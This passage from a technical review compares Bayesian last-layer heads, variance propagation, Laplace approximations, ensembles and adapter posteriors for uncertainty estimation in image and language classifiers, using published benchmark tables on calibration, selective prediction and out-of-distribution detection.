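Their own method, calibrated variance propagation, needs only one pass, in which each activation has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. Suppose an activation with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is multiplied by an independent weight with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The product has mean $\mu m$ and variance

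$$(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)\,v + \sigma^2 m^2.$$

If an activation has mean 2 and variance 0.5 and a weight has mean 1 and variance 0.04, their product has variance 0.52 + 0.16 = 0.68. A linear layer adds up the means and variances of these products, ignoring correlations.

At an activation function, the method computes the mean output over the distribution of inputs, rather than the output for the mean input. For example, a ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and variance 1 passes on 0.40, whereas in the mean-weight network it passes on 0. Normalisation layers divide activations by their typical size, and the method includes the variance in that size, so uncertain activations shrink. Approximation errors build up with depth, and the method corrects for them with a few scaling factors fitted on held-out labels. It samples only at the last step, where it draws logits and averages their softmax values,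 which takes almost no extra time.

The table shows two of the six tests, an ImageNet ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Coverage at 1% risk is the largest share of inputs that the classifier can answer while getting at most 1% of them wrong.

| Prediction | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet | Coverage at 1% risk, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Coverage at 1% risk, CIFAR-100 |
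|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 3.48% | 77.2% | 23.7% | 87.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 1.34% | 77.2% | 23.5% | 87.2% | 51.9% |
| Two samples | 1.18% | 76.4% | 22.2% | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| Four samples | 1.60% | 76.9% | 23.0% | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Variance propagation | 1.40% | 77.5% | 23.8% | 88.1% | 56.9% |

On ImageNet, sampling improved calibration but nothing else in the table. Two samples cut the ECE by two thirds but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 400 extra mistakes on 50,000 images. Temperature scaling achieved almost the same ECE in one pass without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-100, four samples raised coverage by 3.2 points, so the classifier could answer about 320 more of the 10,000 test images at the same error rate. Temperature scaling also reduced the ECE there, from 4.64% to 2.80%, but coverage fell slightly.

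Averages over all six tests, which include two models that answer questions about pictures, show where a few samples help:

| Prediction | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 14.6% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 14.9% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Two samples | 16.7% | 25.7% | 54.3% |
| Four samples | 18.6% | 27.4% | 56.0% |
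| Variance propagation | 19.8% | 29.2% | 58.1% |

With a strict limit on errors, even two samples did better than the mean weights. At 5% risk, two and four samples both did worse. A likely reason is that a strict limit admits only the most confident answers, and a wrong answer stays among them only if every sample gives it a high probability. A looser limit also admits moderately confident answers, and the noise from so few samples changes their ranking and makes some correct answers wrong.

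Variance propagation took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as a single pass and had the best coverage in both tables. Some of its lead comes from higher accuracy, as on CIFAR-100. But on one of the question-answering models, coverage at 1% risk rose from 13.3% to 17.4% while accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 69.3%, so the ranking itself must have improved. The comparison with sampling is a little uneven, since propagation used scaling factors fitted on held-out labels and sampling did not. The comparison also uses at most four samples, because more would have taken much longer than propagation.

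The gain is less impressive on ImageNet. At 0.5% risk, propagation raised coverage from 7.1% to 10.8%, but temperature scaling alone raised it to 10.2%. The 0.6-point difference is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure. Temperature scaling can change coverage here because, with many classes, it can slightly reorder inputs by confidence.

A Bayesian head could avoid the noise, because drawing a hundred samples from it takes little time, but it might not get the rest of the benefit. An earlier one-pass method by Li and colleagues replaces each nonlinear layer with a linear approximation. The mean of every activation stays the same as in the mean-weight network, so the method adds only the variance of the logits. In Wieczorek and colleagues' tests, it improved calibration, but its average coverage at 1% risk was 25.5%, slightly below that of the mean weights.

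Li and colleagues explain that their method rescales all confidences uniformly, which preserves their order. That can't be the full explanation, because the logit variance still differs between inputs, and on a small CIFAR-10 transformer the method did raise coverage at 1% risk, from 26.6% to 28.9%. The differences in variance seem to have usually been only weakly related to errors. A linear Bayesian head is similar to their method, because its mean logits are those given by the mean weights, and sampling adds only the variance.

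### Heads compared with the confidence they already had

The natural way to test a Bayesian head is to keep the backbone fixed and compare the head's ranking of test images with a ranking by the original deterministic head's top softmax probability. Brosse and colleagues did this in 2020 for dropout, heads trained on random resamples of the training set (the bootstrap), and Langevin snapshots, which are copies of the head saved while training continues with added noise. They ranked the images by the top averaged probability and computed the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

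| Dataset | Deterministic | Dropout | Bootstrap | Langevin snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0065 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0925 | 0.0910 | 0.0920 | 0.0915 |
| ImageNet, one added layer | 0.1352 | 0.0974 | 0.0975 | 0.1023 |
| ImageNet, two added layers | 0.1032 | 0.0924 | 0.0947 | 0.0954 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the improvement was 1% to 2%. Brosse and colleagues ran each method once and reported the best of several settings, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. They call the deterministic head a strong baseline on these datasets.

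On ImageNet, dropout on a single added layer gave a much larger reduction, 28%, but adding a second deterministic layer achieved most of that improvement without sampling, lowering the baseline from 0.1352 to 0.1032. Dropout in a two-layer head improved on that stronger baseline by about 10%. Averaging may not account for all of this gain, because the sampled heads also trained for longer than the deterministic one. The accuracy table leaves out ImageNet, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better ranking and how much from fewer mistakes.

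Newer work has done little to settle the question. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* has an almost ideal set-up, with nine heads on one frozen backbone, but reports only ECE, NLL and accuracy, none of which measures ranking. In 2025, Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well several kinds of head predict their own correctness on ImageNet, and heads with a sigmoid or $\Phi$ output did better than softmax heads. This result can't be credited to averaging, because the output functions came with a different training loss and the logarithmic score they used depends on calibration as well as ranking. Muñoz and colleagues' dark-pattern tests also lack a ranking by the deterministic head's confidence.

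Vellenga and colleagues included the ordinary softmax head in their driving tests, but their method's large lead at recognising a removed class disappeared once all runs used the same settings. For ordinary errors, there is little evidence that a Bayesian head improves on a well-trained deterministic one. The gains appear to be a percent or two on medium-sized problems and perhaps more on ImageNet.

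### Far from the training data

The theoretical case for sampling is stronger for unfamiliar inputs. A deterministic network's confidence is known to approach 1 as an input moves further from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the head's weights is enough to prevent this overconfidence.

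A ReLU backbone divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each one. As $\delta$ grows, the scaled input $\delta x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the features are close to $\delta u$ for some fixed vector $u$.

For a linear head with mean weights $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, the logit's mean and standard deviation then grow at the same pace:

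$$\text{mean} \approx \delta\, \bar w^{\top}u = \delta a, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \delta \sqrt{u^{\top} S u} = \delta b$$

The mean-weight prediction uses only the mean. If $a$ is positive, its confidence is the sigmoid of $\delta a$, which tends to 1. The averaged prediction also depends on $b$, and in the probit approximation the $\delta$ cancels out in the limit:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\delta a}{\sqrt{1 + \pi \delta^2 b^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\;\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

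If the mean and standard deviation grow at equal rates ($a = b$), the limit is the sigmoid of 1.60, or 0.83. With $a = b = 1$ and no constant terms, the confidences are:

| Scale δ | Mean-weight confidence | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Sampling shows why the confidence levels off. When $\delta$ is very large, almost every draw of the weights gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the average is the share of draws with a positive logit. Increasing $\delta$ further doesn't change that share. (For $a = b$ the exact share is 0.84, so the probit formula is slightly off.) A fixed temperature can't produce this effect, because the logit still grows with $\delta$ after being divided by a constant.

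The theorem guarantees a limit below 1, but that limit can still be very close to 1. In the earlier Laplace example with $\lambda = 1$, the first "cat" weight had mean 1 and variance of about 0.01, while the snow weight had mean 0 and variance 1. Consider a two-class version with the other logit fixed at 0. As the amount of snow grows, the cat logit's mean stays at 2 and its standard deviation grows, so the confidence falls towards 0.5. If the first feature grows instead, the mean stays about ten times the standard deviation, and the confidence tends to more than 0.999999. The head can therefore give very high confidence to an input with an absurdly large feature value if the variance of that feature's weight is small.

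### Scaled noise and real pictures

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the idea with more than two classes, a case for which they have no proof. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to ordinary networks and measured how well confidence separated familiar test images from unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC for some of the unfamiliar inputs: SVHN (photographed house numbers), LSUN (scenes), EMNIST (handwritten letters) and random noise multiplied by 2,000.

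| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Deterministic | Temperature-scaled | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | scaled noise | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
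| MNIST | scaled noise | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.096 |

An AUROC near zero means that the deterministic network was more confident about the noise than about almost every real image. The Laplace head corrected this completely on the CIFAR datasets. On MNIST it failed, with an average confidence of 0.999 on the noise, which can happen in theory when the mean grows much faster than the standard deviation.

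The gains on real pictures were small. Across all eight pairs of real datasets, the Laplace head's AUROC was 0.003 to 0.031 higher than the temperature-scaled network's, and 0.014 higher on average. That average means that out of 1,000 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the Laplace head gives the unfamiliar one higher uncertainty in about 14 more pairs than the temperature-scaled network does.

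Tuning also contributed to the noise results. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance by rewarding high entropy on random noise images as well as good predictions on ordinary ones, while they fitted the temperature on ordinary images alone. Using noise to set the prior was reasonable, because ordinary validation data contain no information about how a head behaves far from the training data. But someone who sets the prior by marginal likelihood, as many users do, may not get the same protection against overconfidence on such inputs.

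The limit applies to few of the inputs a deployed image classifier would receive. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera can supply an image multiplied by 2,000. Many transformers also normalise the features just before the head. This keeps the feature vector at roughly the same length however extreme the input is, so neither the mean nor the standard deviation can grow indefinitely.

A more important problem in practice is that an unfamiliar picture can have ordinary features. Suppose a wolf, an animal missing from the training data, gets almost the same features as a typical dog. No head can then distinguish the two, and every posterior sample classifies the wolf as a dog with high confidence. House numbers and scenes presumably differ enough from CIFAR's animals and vehicles to avoid the most severe form of this problem, but even for them, the deterministic confidence accounted for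 most of the detection.

### Ranking by confidence or by disagreement

Sampling also lets a program rank inputs by how much their samples disagree instead of by the samples' average. The choice matters for two inputs to a binary head. The first is ambiguous, with a logit of exactly 0 in every sample. The second is the earlier example, whose logit has mean 2 and variance 4.

| Score | Ambiguous input | Uncertain weights |
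|---|---|---|
| Top averaged probability | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation of the probability | 0 | 0.25 |

The ambiguous input has lower confidence and higher entropy, but the other input has higher mutual information and a higher standard deviation, because the samples disagree more about it. If the averaged probabilities are right, the classifier will be wrong about the ambiguous input half the time and about the other input roughly 22% of the time, so confidence ranks them better for finding errors. Disagreement between samples can improve that ranking only where the averaged probabilities are wrong. Disagreement could work better than confidence for finding unfamiliar inputs, since a blurry picture of a familiar animal is ambiguous without being new.

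Measurements support the first half of this argument. In Brosse and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ranking predictions by standard deviation never gave a better risk-coverage curve than ranking them by the deterministic head's confidence. On ImageNet, with one added layer and snapshots from ordinary training without added noise, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.257 when ranking by standard deviation and 0.101 when ranking by averaged confidence. Random ranking would give about 0.31 at the network's accuracy of 69%.

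The second half has weaker support. Brosse and colleagues trained networks on half of the classes in a dataset and treated the other half as unfamiliar, which is harder than telling animals from house numbers. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset | Deterministic confidence | Langevin, averaged confidence | Langevin, standard deviation | Dropout, averaged confidence | Dropout, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
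| MNIST | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.719 |

Neither kind of score is consistently better, and on the CIFAR datasets no score of either kind improves on the deterministic confidence by more than 0.013. A third score, the entropy of the samples' votes for the top class, did much worse. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60 across the last-layer methods, probably because heads fitted to the same features mostly vote for the same class, which makes the score zero for many inputs.

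Mucsányi and colleagues found that mutual information was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, in this case lightly corrupted ImageNet photographs. With a sigmoid output and a last-layer Laplace approximation, the AUROC was 0.6388 for mutual information, 0.6353 for the entropy of the averaged prediction and 0.6321 for the average entropy of the samples. The differences are larger than the variation between runs, so they are probably real, but the largest means only about 7 more correctly ordered pairs in 1,000. All three scores are weak detectors of this kind of corruption. The program also computed them in different ways (from a fitted Dirichlet, a closed formula and 1,000 samples, respectively), so the differences may not come from the choice of score alone.

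Other experiments found the opposite. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that Bayesian networks were marginally better than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 with several scores, but that mutual information performed significantly worse than the other scores. The paper attributes this to the prior, a Gaussian with independent weights. That is plausible, since the prior sets the variance where the data provide no information, and mutual information depends entirely on disagreement between samples.

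The choice of uncertainty score can affect which method appears best. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) trained small networks on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other as the unfamiliar data. Its method, which places the uncertainty on activations instead of weights, had the best AUROC in both directions when the score was mutual information, but in only one when it was entropy. A comparison based on a single score may therefore be misleading.

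In a linear Bayesian head, the variance of the logit, $\phi^{\top} S \phi$, also measures unfamiliarity and can be computed without sampling. In the Laplace example with $\lambda = 1$, this variance was 0.04 for the snowless photograph and 1.04 for the snowy one, a 26-fold difference. In the two-class version, the confidences after averaging are 0.88 and 0.84. Many ordinary snowless photographs would also have a confidence of 0.84, so the averaged probability loses most of the information about unfamiliarity.

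For a Laplace head, this variance grows as the features move in directions that were rare in training, so it is related to detectors that measure distance in feature space directly. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) makes a comparison that could show whether the Bayesian treatment adds anything to these detectors. Every detector uses the same frozen ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 to 94.0% accuracy, and none is given the unfamiliar images beforehand. The baselines for its ensembles of heads include the top softmax probability, the distance to the 50th nearest training image in feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from each class's average relative to their usual spread. All three need one backbone pass and no posterior samples.

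## Whether uncertainty in the head alone is enough

A Bayesian head ignores uncertainty about the features, although the backbone learned them from the same limited data. Suppose every dog in the training photographs stands on a lawn and every cat sits on a sofa. One backbone might learn a feature for grass and another a feature for snouts, and both would fit the training data. With the first backbone, samples from the posterior over the head's weights differ in how they weight grass, but none can use snouts. For a dog on a sofa, all the samples may then predict "cat" with high confidence.

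### Features that fit too closely

Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks*, trace the problem to how training shapes the features. They study regression, where the head predicts a number, and train the backbone to maximise the marginal likelihood. A backbone has so many weights that its features overfit, which limits the head to few alternative curves. The posterior is then too narrow between training points, where several different curves should be plausible.

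Watson and colleagues add a term to the training loss that keeps the slopes of the predicted curves uncertain, because two curves that agree at a training point can still separate away from it if their slopes differ. The features remain deterministic, and they argue that "priors are not required over the feature parameters". Their objection is to overfitted features, so it is narrower than the one about grass and snouts.

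They tested the remedy on datasets with gaps in the training data. On one set of robot measurements, it raised the average log-likelihood (higher is better) from −380 to −52, but an ensemble of separately trained networks reached −7.6. The differences were small on ordinary test data. On a standard concrete-strength dataset, the values were −3.09 without the remedy, −2.97 with it and −3.04 for the ensemble.

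### Adding the earlier layers back

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, attribute the shortcomings of a Bayesian head to leaving out uncertainty in the earlier layers. They approximate the whole network as linear in its weights, near their trained values. Each weight, including those in earlier layers, then has a "feature", which is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. This gradient measures how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly. For a weight in the head, it is the ordinary feature that the weight multiplies.

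A Gaussian over all the weights then gives a Gaussian output, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that such a full-network approximation can also predict in a single pass. But the gradient vector is as long as the list of the network's weights, which makes the posterior expensive to compute. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues therefore approximate the earlier layers' gradients by $A\phi$, a linear function of the ordinary features $\phi$, and fit the matrix $A$ by least squares on the training data. With a prior variance of 1 for every weight, the variance of a logit becomes

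$$v = \phi^{\top}\bigl(C + (I + A^{\top}A)^{-1}\bigr)^{-1}\phi,$$

where $C$ is the contribution of the training data. An ordinary head has $I$ in place of $(I + A^{\top}A)^{-1}$. The correction thus amounts to a wider prior on the head's weights, and a wider prior can't reduce the variance after training. This is why Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues can prove that their variance is never below that of a standard Bayesian last layer.

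In the toy Laplace head, suppose $A^{\top}A = 3I$, so each prior variance rises from 1 to 4. The logit variance of the snowless photograph stays at about 0.04, while that of the snowy photograph rises from 1.04 to 4.04. Lowering the prior precision from 1 to 0.25 would have the same effect. The method can improve on this simpler change only because, in practice, $A$ widens the prior by different amounts in different directions.

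The correction can't help with a wolf whose features match a dog's, because the variance still depends only on $\phi$.

On CIFAR-10, the method improved on the standard last layer in every column, though often by little:

| Method | NLL | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian last layer | 0.58 | 4.6% | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Corrected last layer | 0.56 | 2.9% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
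| Dropout in the whole network | 0.31 | 1.3% | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.47 | 3.0% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Dropout throughout the network had a far better NLL, but it also changes how the network is trained, so the gap can't be attributed to uncertainty in the earlier layers alone. The ensemble's AUROC on SVHN has a standard error of 0.20, which is too large to support any ranking.

Other results in the same paper suggest that Bayesian heads can do better than the standard last layer. In distinguishing white wines from the red wines of the training set, the standard last layer had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the corrected version and 0.95 for a variational last layer, which also has deterministic features. The pattern was the same in a decision task where a program has to explore to find a rare reward. In the hardest version, the loss from poor choices was 55.8 for the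 standard last layer, 21.8 for the corrected one and 24.4 for the variational one. Much of the missing uncertainty could therefore be recovered without modeling uncertainty in the earlier layers.

### Linearising the head or the whole network

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compare two posteriors for the same trained network, one from a linear approximation in the head's weights only and the other from a linear approximation in all the weights. They conclude that the head-only version performs about as well and needs much less computation.

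Their theory compares the two by free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. For regression, it is

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, r^{\top}(K + \lambda\tau I)^{-1} r + \frac{1}{2}\ln|K + \lambda\tau I| + \text{const}.$$

The vector $r$ lists the network's errors on the training targets, $\lambda$ is the prior precision and $\tau$ is the noise variance. The matrix $K$ holds the dot product of every pair of training examples, using their ordinary features in the head-only version and their gradients in the full version. The constant doesn't depend on $K$.

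The main theorem assumes a single-output network with random, untrained weights, and targets that are noise unrelated to the inputs. It also assumes that the number of examples and the layer widths grow together in a fixed ratio. When the layers are far wider than the number of examples, both versions can reach the lowest possible free energy. When the examples far outnumber the width, only the full version can. Real classifiers are usually in the second situation. ImageNet, for example, has about 626 training images for each of the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 passes to its head.

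Wilson and colleagues argue that this disadvantage comes from the random weights. When they trained small networks, the free energy of the head-only version fell below that of the full version. I don't find this very reassuring, because the formula nearly guarantees it. Training drives the errors $r$ towards zero, which leaves only the logarithm of the determinant. The full version's $K$ is the head's $K$ plus a contribution from the earlier layers, and that contribution can't make the determinant smaller. With equal $\lambda$ and $\tau$ and a perfect fit, the free energy of the head-only version therefore can't be higher than that of the full version, and it would be lower still for a head with no uncertainty at all ($K = 0$).

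The case for the head therefore depends on the experiments. To draw a posterior sample, Wilson and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the trained weights, then train the linear approximation until it reproduces the original network's logits on the training set. This removes the noise that affects training predictions and leaves the rest, which in the toy head would include noise on the snow weight.

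Some noise survives in the head even with more training images than features, because the features barely vary in many directions and gradient descent moves very slowly along those. Stopping early leaves the noise there almost unchanged, so the head's uncertainty depends partly on when this second round of training stops.

The table compares ten samples from each version with an ensemble of ten networks. The score is the variance of the top class's probability. "Errors" is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, and "unfamiliar" is the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones.

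| Network and training data | Errors, head only | Errors, full network | Errors, ensemble | Unfamiliar, head only | Unfamiliar, full network | Unfamiliar, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, Fashion-MNIST | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.920 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.826 | 0.770 | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
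| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.847 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.811 | 0.813 | – | 0.773 | 0.796 | – |

The head-only version shows no sign of being worse at finding errors. It was slightly ahead on five of the eight image tasks in the paper, three of which are not in the table. The full network was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. With mutual information as the score, it was ahead on seven of the eight tasks, and its average advantage over all eight was 1.8%. The exception was ImageNet, where it scored 0.895 and the head-only version scored 0.918. The image results have no error bars, so the full network's advantage may be due to chance, but the objection does predict a difference on unfamiliar inputs.

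The savings in time and memory are much clearer. Sampling the CIFAR-100 network took 33 seconds for the head alone, compared with 7 minutes 23 seconds for all the weights. On ImageNet, the head-only version needed 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with 66 for the full version.

These experiments address only part of the objection. Both versions stay close to one trained network, so they test only small changes to its features, which mostly don't matter. A backbone that uses snouts instead of grass is too far from that network for a linear approximation to represent. The evidence is therefore not enough to support Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves. Their image table also omits the deterministic network's own confidence, so readers can't tell from it whether sampling from either version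 was worthwhile.

### Separately trained networks

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. If some networks learn to identify dogs by grass and others by snouts, their predictions will differ for a dog on a sofa. But all of them may rely on the same easily learned feature, because nothing in the training forces them to differ.

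An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the training, storage and inference of one network. The networks share no backbone, so they can't reuse cached features from one another. Wilson and colleagues list almost 47 hours for the ensemble on CIFAR-100, a figure that apparently includes training.

They call the ensemble the strongest method, but their numbers support this mainly for unfamiliar images. In the table, the ensemble is best at finding errors only on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-100 the head-only version is ahead in both columns, although the ensemble leads on unfamiliar images when scored by mutual information (0.891 against 0.878). Their likelihood comparison also understates how well ensembles do, because it takes every method's mean logits from the same single network and so leaves out the ensemble's better average prediction.

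An ensemble did not perform best in the earlier comparison of heads on frozen CIFAR features. All the methods shared one backbone, so the ensemble's members presumably differed only in their heads. This result is therefore not evidence against ensembles whose members learn different features.

If an ensemble covers different trained networks and a Bayesian head covers the uncertainty around each one, combining them should work better than using either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using two image datasets, film-review sentences and a set of molecules. They trained 30 networks for each task, built ensembles of up to 20 and gave every member its own posterior. The table shows the average rank among five methods by the log-probability of the correct answers (1 is best).

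| Networks | Ordinary networks | With last-layer Laplace heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The Laplace head helps a single network and an ensemble of two, but with five or more networks the ordinary ensemble is better. Too few samples can't explain this, since the results had levelled off by 200 samples. Posteriors over all the weights showed the same general trend.

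A likely reason is that each network's posterior softens the predictions and averaging softens them again. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each network's posterior separately, so each network was reasonably calibrated before they averaged it with the others. In the binary example, one head with a logit variance of 4 has a confidence of 0.78. If the members' mean logits also have a variance of 4, the total variance is 8 and the confidence falls to 0.73. In line with this, shrinking the posteriors inside the ensemble improved the predictions in nearly every case they tried.

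The combined version was still very slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but its predictions on familiar ones were worse. Jordahn and colleagues recommend last-layer methods when memory limits the number of networks, and ordinary ensembles otherwise.

### Many heads on one backbone

An ensemble of several heads on a single backbone takes less compute and memory than an ensemble of full networks. Ten linear heads, each mapping ResNet-18's 512 features to ten classes, have 51,300 parameters in total, under half a percent of the backbone's 11 million. The backbone runs once per input, as with cached features.

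Getting the heads to disagree is difficult. The loss of a linear softmax head with weight decay has a single minimum, so heads that train for long enough on the same features all end up with the same weights. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) therefore add a term to the loss that pushes the heads' predictions apart on chosen inputs. These inputs can be images from another dataset or training images whose patches have been shuffled.

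They tested this on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The last two columns give the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from clear digits and from ambiguous ones:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Clear or unfamiliar | Ambiguous or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.0% | 0.581 | 2.8% | 0.977 | 0.761 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 80.7% | 0.559 | 2.0% | 0.984 | 0.932 |
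| Ten heads | 83.5% | 0.483 | 1.0% | 0.994 | 0.962 |
| Ten heads, pushed apart on letters | 83.5% | 0.489 | 1.2% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Five networks | 83.3% | 0.503 | 5.0% | 0.990 | 0.939 |

Ten heads did at least as well as five whole networks in every column, but some of their improvement over the single network came from retraining. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points, and averaging nearly identical heads on fixed features could hardly produce that gain alone. The original head was probably not well fitted.

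Pushing the heads apart in this way helped most with separating ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images, and it worked on kinds of images that were absent from training. Pushing them apart on the training digits instead made this separation slightly worse. A detector that measures how densely the training features surround an input scored 0.9996 on the same test, with a single head and no sampling.

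In *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery*, Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2025) use 100 linear heads to pick out seafloor photographs that an expert should check. They train the heads together with the backbone and rely on random starting weights to make the heads differ. They report nearly the same performance as deep ensembles and whole-network sampling, with over 95% fewer parameters. A Bayesian head with cached features would save about as much, so the reason to choose a committee is that it is simpler.

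### Language models used as classifiers

Wilson and colleagues repeated their comparison on a language model. They attached a classification head to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model to tell positive from negative film reviews. They sampled from both posteriors and measured how well the variance of the samples identified errors.

| Posterior over | AUROC for errors | Time | Memory |
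|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Head only | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

The ± values are standard deviations over five runs, so the difference of 0.019 is within the noise. But five runs are too few to prove the two versions equal, and a real advantage of 0.04 for the full version would also fit these numbers. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. The test does establish that the full version took ten times as long to run and used more than three times as much memory.

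For larger models, few people would try a posterior over all the weights. These models are often fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which keep each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and add a product of two thin matrices, giving $W + UV$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 8, this reduces the number of trained parameters from 16.8 million to 65,536. A posterior over $U$ and $V$ is small enough to store, and it lets the features vary, which addresses the objection that a Bayesian head alone leaves them fixed.

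But prediction can take a lot of computation even when the posterior is small. Adapters are usually spread throughout the model's layers, so caching saves little and each sample needs nearly a full pass. For a text of 200 tokens, one pass through the Mistral model from the dark-pattern tests takes about 1.4 trillion multiply-adds. Ten adapter samples take about 14 trillion, whereas ten samples of the Bayesian head add only 0.006% to the computation for a single pass.

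A linear approximation in the adapter weights would avoid the repeated passes, but it requires the gradient of every class's logit for each text, which is manageable with two classes but takes a lot of computation with a thousand.
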